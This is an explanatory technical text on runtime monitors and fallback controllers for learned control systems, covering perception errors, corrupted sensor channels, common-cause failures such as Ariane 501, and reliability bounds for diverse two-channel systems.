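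Bloomfield and Rushby's *Models Are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) argues that assuring a system requires an accurate model of its surroundings, but that a self-driving car builds this model with a learned perception system whose accuracy nobody can assure. Assurance in this sense requires engineers to understand a component well enough to predict its behaviour, and nobody understands a large network that well. A proof would also need an exact definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, which nobody can write.

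Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software variously classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited a second before acting, because the developers wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. The sensors had supplied enough data, but the software built a wrong model of the scene from it. A monitor using the same model would have classified the car as recoverable until it was too late to stop.

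A cruder guard could brake for anything in the car's lane. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it would stop the car for a drifting plastic bag, and would react to a person on the kerb only after that person had stepped into the road.

In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), the same two researchers object to the growing emphasis on "safe AI" and want engineers to concentrate on the safe use of AI. For a monitor, that means finding out how wrong its inputs can be and designing the rest of the system to tolerate that error. The right design depends on whether the error is within a known bound, occurs randomly at a known rate, or neither.

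### When the error has a known bound

Suppose the monitor measures the distance to the lorry to within one metre and the car's speed to within 0.5 metres per second. It must act as if the lorry were a metre closer than measured and the car half a metre per second faster. At a measured speed of 20 metres per second, this increases the trigger distance from 42.5 to 45.4 metres, so the trigger boundary moves further inside the recoverable set. The distance error accounts for one metre of the increase and the speed error for the other 1.9. If the lorry is actually a metre further away than measured and the car half a metre per second slower, the fallback takes over almost six metres earlier than necessary.

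More generally, the monitor can keep track of every state that is consistent with its measurements and hand over control if any of them lies beyond the trigger boundary. Such a monitor cannot miss a danger while the true state is among those it considers. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* proves this for learned control of a mobile phone network and calculates the cost. If the total measurement noise is at most n, the uncertainty about the quantity that matters for safety is at most

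2n/γ,

where γ measures how strongly a change in that quantity shows up in the measurements. The learned controller keeps control throughout its intended region only if this uncertainty fits into the gap between the region and the trigger.

In the paper's example, a load of 1 means a cell of the network is overloaded. The learned controller should be free to run up to a load of 0.20, and the trigger is at 0.30, which leaves a gap of 0.10. With γ at 0.913, a noise limit of 0.03 gives an uncertainty of 0.066, which fits within the gap. A noise limit of 0.1 gives 0.22, which is larger than the gap, so the fallback would keep interrupting a network that was working normally. Poor measurements therefore reduce performance but not safety, as long as the noise stays below its limit.

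Learned detectors rarely have such a limit. A detector may locate most lorries to within half a metre, but if it misses one, that lorry is absent from the monitor's set of possible states. Widening the margin around detected objects does not help.

### When the error is random

If no fixed bound holds, the engineer can try to measure how often the monitor fails. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* describes work by Kaczmarek (2026) that treats the monitor as an unreliable sensor. Kaczmarek bounds the risk of failure over a fixed period using the monitor's measured rate of missed dangers, its rate of false alarms and the spread of its delays.

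The simplest bound of this kind adds up probabilities. If the monitor misses a danger with probability m and detects it too late with probability l, the chance of at least one failure in N dangerous encounters is at most

N(m + l).

For example, if m and l are both one in 10,000 and the learned driver never brakes by itself, the risk over 1,000 encounters is at most 20%. If the learned driver fails to brake in only one encounter in 1,000, the bound falls to 0.02%, but only if its failures are independent of the monitor's. They may not be independent if, for instance, the driver and the monitor rely on the same camera.

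Misses are also unlikely to be independent from one image to the next. Five images in a row show the same lorry in the same light, so a detector that misses it in the first will probably miss it in the others. If the detector misses a lorry in 10% of images, assuming independence would put the chance of missing it in all five at 1 in 100,000. That figure is probably far too low, so the engineer has to count missed lorries rather than missed images.

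Delay and false alarms trade off against each other. A monitor that waits for three detections in a row before it acts will brake less often for harmless objects such as plastic bags. But at ten images a second, it will also react 0.2 seconds later, which adds about six metres to the trigger distance.

A statistical check can also fail because the learned controller is allowed to try again. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) considers a monitor that wrongly accepts an unsafe command 5% of the time. If a planner proposes ten unsafe commands and the system carries out the first one accepted, an unsafe command has a 40% chance of getting through. With fifty proposals, the chance is 92%. These figures assume independent errors. If the monitor instead accepts either all of the unsafe proposals or none of them, retrying adds no risk,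 but the engineer seldom knows which is the case.

Wan and colleagues avoid the problem by having the monitor first compute a set of commands that are safe in every state the measurements have not excluded. The learned controller may then choose any command from the set, and it can retry as often as it likes. They bound the total probability of breaking a constraint by

Γ + ε₁ + ε₂ + … + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the set of states the monitor considers. Each ε is the probability of an error in computing the safe commands at one step, and η is the probability that the fallback or the proof about it fails for some other reason. If a fixed calculation finds the safe commands, every ε is zero. The remaining statistical risk in operation then comes from estimating the state, and retraining the learned controller does not change the bound.

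Γ is easy to underestimate. If the state has 13 components, each with its own 95% interval, and the errors are independent, all 13 intervals are correct at once only about 51% of the time. The estimate must also remain correct for the whole trip.

### Situations that look the same

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that no monitor can beat. Suppose that in fog the road ahead is either clear or blocked by a lorry, and that holding speed is safe only if it is clear. Let α be the probability that the monitor allows the car to hold its speed when the lorry is there, and β the probability that it refuses when the road is clear. Let δ measure how well the sensors can tell the two situations apart, from 0 if they produce the same data in both to 1 if the data always differ. Then

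α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The inequality follows from the definition of δ as the largest difference that the lorry's presence can make to the probability of any result, including the monitor allowing the command. If the monitor allows the command with probability at most α when the lorry is there, it does so with probability at most α + δ when the road is clear. The probability that it allows the command on a clear road is 1 − β, so 1 − β ≤ α + δ.

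If the fog makes the two situations indistinguishable, a monitor that lets the car drive at the lorry only 1% of the time must also refuse at least 99% of the time on a clear road. If δ is 0.6, it must refuse at least 39% of the time. A better sensor can lower this minimum by raising δ, but a better algorithm cannot, because the information is missing from the measurements.

The designer cannot rely on the monitor to guess correctly which of the two situations it is in, but driving in fog is still possible. The designer can exclude the dangerous situation beforehand, for example by operating only on a closed road where nothing can stop. The monitor can also restrict the car to commands that are safe in both situations, such as slowing to a speed at which it can stop within the distance it can see. If there is no such command, the monitor has to use the fallback.

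### When some measurements are corrupted

A stuck sensor, a wrong calibration or deliberate interference can make a measurement wrong by any amount, and the rate of such errors is unknown. The monitor then needs enough correct measurements to determine the state, even when there is no indication of which ones are wrong.

Three thermometers in the same tank illustrate the condition. If one is wrong, the monitor can use the value on which the other two agree. With only two thermometers, it can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which one is right. To tolerate one corrupted channel, the monitor must therefore be able to determine the temperature after losing any two channels.

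*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* extends this to a plant whose channels measure different quantities over time. A plant is 2q-sparse observable if an engineer could remove any 2q measurement channels and still work out the state from the history of the rest. The number is 2q rather than q because two different states can each fit the same readings if a different group of q channels is assumed to be wrong in each case. If the remaining channels do not distinguish between these states, the monitor cannot determine which is correct.

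The paper proves that, without measurement noise, a monitor can tolerate q corrupted channels if and only if the plant meets this condition. The result applies to monitors that interrupt the learned controller only after the state has crossed the trigger boundary. The "only if" half also assumes that the learned controller's commands can drive the plant into the states that the monitor cannot distinguish.

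However, the monitor needs only the part of the state that determines whether the plant is safe, so the number of corrupted channels it can tolerate depends on the constraint. The paper's example is a simulated ring of six network cells with eight measurement channels. Six of the channels come from users' phones, and the other two are counters inside the base stations, which the phones cannot falsify.

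| What has to stay within its limit | Corrupted channels the monitor can tolerate |
|---|---|
| The load of each of the six cells | 1 |
| The load of one cell, or of two on opposite sides of the ring | 2 |
| The total load | 3 |

The constraint on total load is easier to monitor because it protects against less. One cell can be overloaded while the total is normal. An engineer who rewrites a constraint to suit the sensors has to check that it still excludes the original hazard. A narrower constraint does not always help. One that covers three of the six cells brings the number back down to 1.

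Adding a trusted measurement has a larger effect. With three trusted counters, the monitor can tolerate two corrupted channels if any channel may be corrupt. If only the phones' measurements can be corrupt, it can tolerate corruption in all six, because the three counters alone determine the state. Two counters cannot determine the state, and with them the monitor still tolerates only one corrupted channel. For a car, the equivalent would be a few simple sensors that measure the distance to an obstacle without any learned component.

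These numbers come from a linear model of one small network, with the same channels corrupted throughout, and the paper emphasizes the mechanisms more than the exact figures. Small errors in the model can also change the result. In a model fitted to recorded data, an error of about 0.14% in the equations raised the calculated number from 1 to 3. An assessor should therefore check how strongly the remaining channels respond to a change in the state, compared with the noise. A response far below the noise is useless in practice, even though it is enough in theory to determine the state.

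If the plant does not meet the condition, the monitor can still keep it safe by acting on the worst state consistent with the measurements. Corrupted channels can then trigger the fallback when the plant is not in danger, so the system needs a safe state it can hold for as long as the corruption lasts.

The paper also considers monitors that read only messages from the learned agents they supervise and check whether the agents agree. Such a monitor cannot tolerate any corruption of this kind. In a simulation with five agents, the monitor identified a single agent that reported something wrong. But when all five reasoned correctly from misleading data, their reports agreed closely enough that trust stayed high while the plant left the allowable set.

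### A simple detector beside the learned one

One way to reduce the dependence on learned perception is to give the monitor its own detector, simple enough to analyse. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which uses a conventional program to group laser returns into objects. It does not identify what it detects. Its designers proved that the program will detect any obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height y satisfies

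y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. If the learned system misses an obstacle that this detector finds in the car's way, the monitor brakes to a stop.

The formula also limits the car's speed. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The program is then certain to detect an obstacle 0.8 metres high from 60 metres away, one 0.5 metres high from 30 metres, and a person lying on the road, perhaps 0.3 metres high, from only 10 metres. With the delay and brakes assumed for the car behind the lorry, these distances allow speeds of about 24, 16 and 8 metres per second. Covering smaller obstacles requires a lower speed, so the designer has to decide how small an obstacle the guarantee must cover.

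Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it may stop unnecessarily for a car parked beside the road. Synergistic Simplex lets the monitor use the learned system's lane detection. The monitor then brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, releases the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores anything farther to the side.

Safety standards normally forbid a safety function from using the output of an unverified one, so Bansal and colleagues define which outputs they consider admissible. They draw the software as a graph whose arrows show how errors can spread. The monitor may use a learned function only if no path of arrows connects that function to the learned obstacle detector in either direction. This excludes the processing that feeds the detector, because one error there could mislead both the detector and the monitor. It also excludes functions that depend on the detector,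 because using them would create a loop that the analysis does not cover.

The design was tested in simulation by making the learned driver act as if an obstacle were not there, with ten runs in each setting.

| System | Collisions with an obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed with an obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | None | 1 of 10 |
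| Synergistic Simplex | None | 7 of 10 |

In a separate simulator, the monitor also passed verified obstacle positions back to the learned planner so that the planner could change lanes before the monitor had to brake. The car completed 29 of 39 runs. The driving network in the main test could not take these positions as input, so no system has yet used both links.

The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles, or ones moving away, and assumes that the sensors work. Bansal and colleagues argue that using lane detection does not weaken it, because a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. Their own formula shows a cost, though. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error alone makes the car unsafe, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the monitor. If lane and obstacle detection both fail, the risk is f₁ with Perception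 Simplex and

f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁)

with Synergistic Simplex. With f₁ at 0.1 and the others at 0.5, it rises from 10% to about 33%, compared with 55% for the learned driver alone. In the test system, one network produced both outputs from the same camera and laser data. The absence of an arrow between two functions does not mean that they fail independently, so an assessor should ask how often they fail together.

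Another approach uses learned perception in normal operation and a fallback that works without it. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone proposed an early version in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023). Their controller repeatedly plans a short stretch ahead and accepts a plan only if it can still switch to a recovery plan that doesn't use the perception system. A monitor, calibrated on recorded cases, triggers the recovery when perception errors exceed what the controller can tolerate. They tested it on a simulated taxiing aircraft. An aircraft alone on a taxiway can stop safely without its camera, but a car in traffic may not have such a recovery plan.

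### Testing the certificate in operation

Even with a correct state estimate, a monitor can mispredict what the plant will do next. It may rely on a barrier certificate that engineers proved for a model, or that a network learned in simulation, and the real plant may behave differently. Two papers from October 2026 test during operation whether such a certificate still holds.

Both deal with plants with random disturbances, for which the certificate's conditions apply only on average. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves towards a target in steps of one centimetre but slips back one centimetre a quarter of the time. The certificate is the distance to the target, which should fall by half a centimetre per step on average. Some slips are expected, so a single one doesn't show that the model is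 wrong, but too many do.

The monitor accumulates evidence by placing imaginary bets against the certificate. It starts with a wealth of 1 and raises the alarm if its wealth reaches 20. Each step forward scores −¼ and each slip ¾, so the average score is zero if the model is right. With a stake of one half, the monitor multiplies its wealth by 0.875 after a step forward and by 1.375 after a slip. If the certificate holds, no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. If a steeper slope makes the robot slip half the time, the wealth grows by about 20% every two steps and typically reaches 20 after about 33 steps.

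Giacobbe and colleagues tested several ways of choosing the stake. The one that gave more weight to earlier measurements from nearby states was best at finding faults that occur only in part of the state space. It produced these results in 50 simulated runs of each fault:

| Fault | Runs with an alarm | Median delay in measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Building with 8% heating loss | 50 | 3,043 |
| Building with 12% heating loss | 50 | 732 |
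| Tanks with a burst probability of 0.35 | 0 | – |
| Tanks with a burst probability of 0.45 | 34 | 28,507 |
| Linear controller with commands 5% too weak | 16 | – |
| Linear controller with commands 20% too weak | 50 | 2,264 |

At ten measurements a second, 2,264 measurements take almost four minutes. A test this slow cannot prevent an imminent collision, but it can show that a fleet's brakes are wearing faster than modelled. The 5% limit applies to false alarms, not missed faults. The linear controller with slightly weak commands violated the certificate's condition at every step, but the monitor missed the violation in 34 of 50 runs.

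*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of test to learned certificates and adds a setting that makes the monitor slower to raise an alarm early in a run. With a 5% limit on false alarms, the default setting requires a wealth of almost 1,100 to raise an alarm at the start of a run and lowers this to 20 by the end. A quicker setting gives earlier alarms but loses the 5% guarantee. The limit applies to each run separately, so a fleet making 1,000 trips could have 50 false alarms even if every certificate were valid.

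In an experiment with a learned robot policy that takes images and instructions as input, connecting the alarm to a preset intervention reduced the number of unsafe runs. Evaluating the certificate and running the monitor's test added 0.43 milliseconds per step. Cao and colleagues stress that the monitor tests the certificate and does not predict danger. A plant can move towards an unsafe state without triggering an alarm if its movement is consistent with the certificate.

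Neither test can make up for poor perception, because both depend on the monitor observing the state. If the detector misses the lorry, the monitor evaluates the certificate for an empty road and may fail to detect the danger.

### Judging the monitor's inputs

An assessor can start with the trigger condition and trace each quantity in it back to a sensor. For the car, the quantities are its speed, the obstacle's speed and the distance between them. Any learned component between a sensor and the trigger needs either an independent check or a measured failure rate. For each remaining measurement, the developer should state an error bound and the weather, distances and objects for which it holds, then recalculate the trigger distance using the worst case for every error.

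The most direct test is to delete an object from the learned detector's output while leaving it on the test track. If the monitor no longer brakes, it depends on the detector it is meant to check. The assessor can then disable the other inputs one at a time, and in pairs if the design is supposed to tolerate one corrupted channel. After each removal, the remaining inputs should still show whether the car is recoverable.

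An empty list of obstacles can mean either that the road is clear or that the detector has failed. The monitor should therefore treat the road as clear only where a working sensor has recently measured free space. It should treat an area as possibly occupied if the data is old, the view is blocked or the area is beyond the sensor's range. Engineers can test this by covering the lens, freezing the image and delaying the signal.

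The assessor should also look for pairs of situations that produce similar measurements but need different responses, such as a bridge over the road and a lorry across it. For each pair, the developer should be able to name the measurement that separates them or show that the car's response is safe in both.

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than one obstacle in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 independent encounters without a miss. A million images of the same 200 obstacles would not be enough. The encounters also have to include the conditions in which the learned driver fails, because that is when the car depends on the monitor.

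## Checking that both controllers cannot fail together

A monitor that detects a lorry in time is useful only if the fallback can still brake. A common-cause failure makes the learned controller and its fallback fail at once, so two controllers that each rarely fail may fail together far more often than we would expect from their separate records.

### Why the probabilities do not multiply

A demand is any situation that needs action to keep the plant safe. Suppose the learned controller fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the fallback would fail on 1 in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both would fail on 1 demand in 10 million. But if the fallback also fails in 5% of the cases where the learned controller fails, both fail on about 5 demands in a million, 50 times as often.

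The system needs the fallback only when the learned controller has failed, so the relevant figure is the fallback's failure rate in those cases, not its average over all demands. Here that rate is 1 in 20. Making the fallback ten times more reliable in ordinary conditions would hardly change the chance that both controllers fail together.

The two controllers can fail together even if they have no parts in common. Suppose 2% of demands occur in snow, where the learned controller fails 1 time in 200 and the fallback 1 time in 20, and neither ever fails in clear weather. Their overall failure rates are still 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Even if their failures in snow are independent of each other, both fail on

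0.02 × 1/200 × 1/20 = 5 demands in a million.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula. If the controllers' average failure probabilities are a and b, the probability that both fail is

ab + Cov(θ₁, θ₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are their failure probabilities on each particular kind of demand. The covariance is positive if both controllers find the same demands difficult. If the fallback instead coped well with snow and failed only on steep hills in clear weather, the covariance would be negative and the pair would do better than independence predicts. Engineers want a fallback with different weaknesses, but they can't calculate the covariance from the two average failure rates.

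Engineers can estimate what fraction of the learned controller's failures the fallback shares by running the fallback on those failures. To show with 95% confidence that the fallback fails on fewer than 5% of them, they need 59 independent failures, and the fallback must handle all 59. If the learned controller fails once in 10,000 demands, collecting that many failures takes about 590,000 demands.

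### Twenty-seven programs with shared mistakes

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested thoroughly.

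Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs' failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, these two would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

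The programmers had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line but missed one of the two ways this can happen. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs. One of Knight and Leveson's explanations is that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same error. They did not think the specification was to blame.

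The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson caution that the result may not extend to other programs and does not show that multiple versions are useless. A neural network and a braking law also differ more than two student programs do, but that difference helps only if it makes the fallback work well in the cases the network handles poorly.

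Cost used to be a major obstacle to writing several versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with this again because language models make programs cheap to produce. An engineer could now have a model write several fallbacks in an afternoon, but would still have to test whether they fail on the same inputs.

### A backup with the same software

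The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, had a backup for the unit that measured its orientation and movement. Both units had identical hardware and software. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed exceeded 32,767, the maximum for the 16-bit integer that had to store it. In response, the software shut down the unit's processor.

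The backup unit failed first, and the active unit failed for the same reason one 72-millisecond cycle later, so the flight computer had no working unit to switch to. It used the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket began to break up about 39 seconds after the start of the flight sequence.

The calculation that failed was useful only before lift-off. It kept running during flight because of a requirement from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly than Ariane 5. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error but protected only four, because they believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight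 data would have exposed the problem.

The board traced the decision to shut down the processor to a habit of planning only for random hardware failures. Switching to the backup makes sense when a circuit breaks, because the backup's circuit is probably sound, but when the design is wrong, the same response shuts down two units with working hardware. The board suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates instead. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised to stop faults from shutting down the processor and to review how the rocket handled double failures.

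For the same reason, a second copy of a learned controller is a poor fallback. It protects against a broken chip, but both copies will mishandle the same images.

### Tracing what the controllers share

Safety cases for learned systems have to address this problem explicitly. In their templates for such cases, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list too little independence between a learned sensor and its guard as a reason to doubt the argument. They suggest giving the guard a different type of input data or a different computer. Otherwise, the developer has to justify the remaining dependence and allow for it when calculating confidence.

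An engineer can look for shared causes of failure by tracing each controller from its sensors to its actuators, then checking who wrote its requirements and where they expected it to work.

| Shared cause | How it could defeat both controllers | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | A faulty gyroscope gives both the wrong rate of turn | A second sensor that works on a different principle |
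| Power | A short circuit in the network's computer cuts the common supply | A separate supply for the fallback and its actuators |
| Processor | The chip overheats and stops | A second processor |
| Memory and timing | The network overwrites the fallback's data or delays its commands | Fixed shares of memory and processor time |
| Actuators | A jammed brake valve obeys neither controller | A second way to brake |
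| Specification | Both teams work from a document that omits a hazard | Requirements for the fallback taken directly from the hazard analysis |
| Conditions outside the operating domain | Ice confuses the network and makes the fallback's braking model wrong | Limits on where and when the vehicle drives, with a margin |

*SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a survey of faults in computer-controlled machines, gives examples of several of these. A loud tone at the right pitch can make a drone's gyroscope resonate and report false movements. A delayed task can invalidate a stability proof that assumes a fixed sampling rate. A new payload changes how a drone responds and can make it unstable if nobody updates its controller. Such a payload could also both take a learned controller outside its training data and make the fallback's model wrong.

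Errors in a specification are harder to find because every component may work as its designers intended. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005, although its other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever was judged healthier. The computer in use had faults, including one that stopped it from sending commands to the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel level, but the warning system ignored that device unless both computers had failed. The designers had misjudged what made a computer healthy, and this mistake disabled both the pumps and the alarm.

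Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check a property taken from the system's safety case, such as how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, rather than the detailed requirements of the software it monitors. For a learned driving controller, that means checking the distance to the obstacle. The network should never be able to suppress the monitor's alarm by reporting that it is working correctly.

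Conditions outside the operating domain are especially dangerous because the system is most likely to need its fallback then. In May 1997, while the pilots of an Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls, the aircraft rolled faster than 40 degrees per second. A monitor treated any roll rate above that limit as a sign of faulty data, so it triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays. The monitor met its specification, but its designers had not allowed for a stalled aircraft.

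### A fallback that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby propose a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. Their method came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station's main protection system contains about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut down the reactor, and an assessor might reasonably believe its design has no faults.

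They call such a channel "possibly perfect". Perfect means that it will never fail critically because of its design, however long it runs. Let p be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand, and q the probability that the simple one is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. If either channel works, the system is safe. The system can therefore fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
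2. Assume the worst about an imperfect simple channel, namely that it fails every time the complex one does.
3. Imperfection is a fixed property of the simple channel and does not vary from one demand to the next. If p and q are known, learning that the simple channel is imperfect therefore says nothing about whether the complex one will fail on this demand.

It follows that

probability of system failure ≤ p × q.

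If the learned controller fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the fallback has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system fails on at most 1 demand in a million. This bound still holds in the snow example, because step 2 already assumes that all the failures coincide.

The number q is the probability that the fallback is imperfect, not the rate at which it fails. A fallback known to fail on 1 demand in 1,000 is certainly imperfect, so q is 1 and the bound is no better than for the learned controller alone. For the same reason, developers can't keep claiming that the fallback is perfect if a final test or proof attempt finds a fault. Littlewood and Rushby say the developers must then replace the whole channel.

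A formal proof is strong evidence that q is small, because it covers every demand that its specification describes, while a test covers only the demands that someone tried. But the proof does not make q zero, because the specification may be wrong, the plant may differ from its model, or the proof tool may contain a bug. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of q between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for a simple and thoroughly analysed channel.

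The bound also assumes that the channels share almost no machinery and that either can make the system safe by itself. A learned controller that drives continuously does not quite fit this description, so Littlewood and Rushby give a separate formula for a monitored system:

failure rate ≤ M + F × q.

F is the rate at which the main controller would violate a safety requirement, and M is the rate of failures from shared parts such as sensors. For example, if the learned controller would violate a requirement once in 10,000 hours and q is 1 in 1,000, the second term, F × q, is one failure in 10 million hours. In a Simplex design, q has to include failures of the monitor, the switch and the fallback, because a flaw in any of them can cause a crash.

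A monitor can also do harm by acting when nothing is wrong, as happened on the A300. A second formula of the same form covers these false alarms. If they are dangerous, as sudden full braking on a motorway would be, there must also be strong evidence that the monitor will not raise them.

### Doubts about the bound

An assessor never knows p and q exactly, and beliefs about them may be linked. If the learned controller fails in testing, for example, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the problem and so lose confidence in the fallback too. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a probability C for everything that could defeat both channels:

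probability of system failure ≤ C + p × q.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which is also the recommended limit for claims about common-cause faults in British civil nuclear systems. With the earlier values of p and q, the total is 11 in a million, and 10 of those come from C. A better network or a more thorough proof of the fallback's code would therefore hardly improve the result. They accept that this may be a good reason to distrust claims of extremely high reliability, but they also think their treatment may be too crude for such systems.

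An assessor whose beliefs about p and q are not independent can still multiply the two claimed bounds and add the two doubts. Suppose the assessor is 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that q is below 1 in 10,000. The doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 1 in 100 million.

The meaning of "probability of perfection" is also unclear, since a program either has a fault or does not. Littlewood and Rushby treat the program as a random draw from all the programs that the same development process could have produced. They admit that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities, so they had little idea what values assessors would choose.

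Test results may not help either. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, point out that a long run without failures could mean that a program is perfect or that it fails extremely rarely. Under the most cautious assumptions, even an infinite run of successes does not raise confidence in perfection. They therefore replace perfection with quasi-perfection, a failure probability of at most some tiny number ε. If q is now the probability that the fallback is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

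ε(1 − q) + p × q.

The paper's example is a reactor protection system that faces about 100 demands in its lifetime. For a 99% chance of no failure, ε has to be about 1 in 10,000. That may be good enough for one channel, but if p is also 1 in 10,000, the new bound is still about 1 in 10,000, so adding the fallback doesn't strengthen the claim. If ε is instead 1 in 10 million and q is 1 in 100, the bound is about 1.1 in a million.

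For learned controllers, the most serious difficulty is the monitor's input. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the match between a monitored property and the real event should be measured by its reliability, not judged as perfect or imperfect, because it varies from one demand to another. A monitor that relies on learned perception can therefore compare distances perfectly but still fail to detect some lorries. An assessor has to count the lorries it misses as failures, and add to M those that the learned driver also misses.

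*Reasoning About the Reliability of Multi-version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* (Burns and Littlewood, 2010) extends the approach to real-time systems, in which a correct command can still cause a failure by arriving late.

### Isolating the fallback

Isolation prevents a crash, delay or intrusion in the learned controller's software from spreading to the fallback. The most direct method is to give each controller its own computer, but this adds weight, cost and power consumption. The alternative is a hypervisor, a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides one computer into virtual machines, each with its own operating system.

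In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two systems with a hypervisor called CLARE. In both, one virtual machine runs the neural network under Linux. The other reads the sensors the fallback needs, runs the monitor and fallback, and sends the final commands to the motors. The hypervisor also partitions the processor's cache and reserves memory bandwidth, so the network can't slow the fallback by flooding memory with requests.

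The first system balances a pendulum on a rotating arm and issues a command every 4 milliseconds. The network runs on three processor cores, and the fallback runs on a separate core with a simple real-time operating system. The fallback takes over if the pendulum leaves the region from which it can recover, or if the network's command does not arrive in time. Nesti and colleagues measured 10,000 cycles, and the network's slowest response took 3.976 milliseconds, only 24 microseconds less than the limit. If the network misses a deadline, the fallback can still take over, though the system performs less well.

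The second system is a small rover that drives along a corridor and updates its commands every 100 milliseconds. Near an obstacle, its fallback limits the speed first to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1, before stopping the rover. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the fallback issued a stop command within one update. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's maximum speed to 2 metres per second. The fallback reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without a safety stop.

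These tests show that the fallback can contain bad commands from the network, but the controllers still share a chip. On the rover they also share a lidar, because the fallback's virtual machine processes the lidar's measurements and passes the distances to the network. If the lidar misses the box, neither controller detects it. Nesti and colleagues recommend a separate check for sensor faults but leave it outside their study. Both of the rover's virtual machines also run the same version of Linux, although the fallback's copy is reduced and has no internet access. A flaw in the code they share could affect both controllers, much as the shared software did on Ariane.

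Separate computers would stop the controllers from depending on one chip, but they would still depend on one lidar. Ariane's two units had separate processors, but both failed because they ran the same software on similar measurements.

### Hidden faults in a fallback that rarely runs

If the learned controller breaks, someone usually notices. A fallback that has not run for months may have a corroded connector or a seized valve without any sign of trouble. The system can therefore crash even if the two controllers fail months apart, for example if the fallback fails unnoticed in March and the learned controller fails in May.

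Regular tests limit how long such a fault can stay hidden. If faults occur at a rate λ and a test every T hours finds and repairs them, a fault stays hidden for half an interval on average. The fallback is therefore unavailable for a fraction of about

λT/2

of the time, as long as λT is small. With one fault per 100,000 hours and a test every 1,000 hours, this is 0.5%. The risk is not constant, since it is close to zero just after a test and almost 1% just before the next one.

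An average unavailability of 0.5% means the fallback is missing on 1 demand in 200. If its design fails on 1 demand in 1,000, hidden faults are five times as likely as design flaws to make it fail. Testing it every 100 hours would reduce the average to 0.05%, or 1 demand in 2,000.

More frequent tests are not always better, because the fallback may be unavailable during the test itself. If each test takes s hours, the total unavailability is about

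λT/2 + s/T,

which is lowest when T = √(2s/λ). For a six-minute test and the same fault rate, the best interval is about 141 hours, and the fallback is unavailable about 0.14% of the time. A car can avoid this cost by testing its fallback while parked, before each trip. A plant that runs all year may need a second fallback to cover for the one under test.

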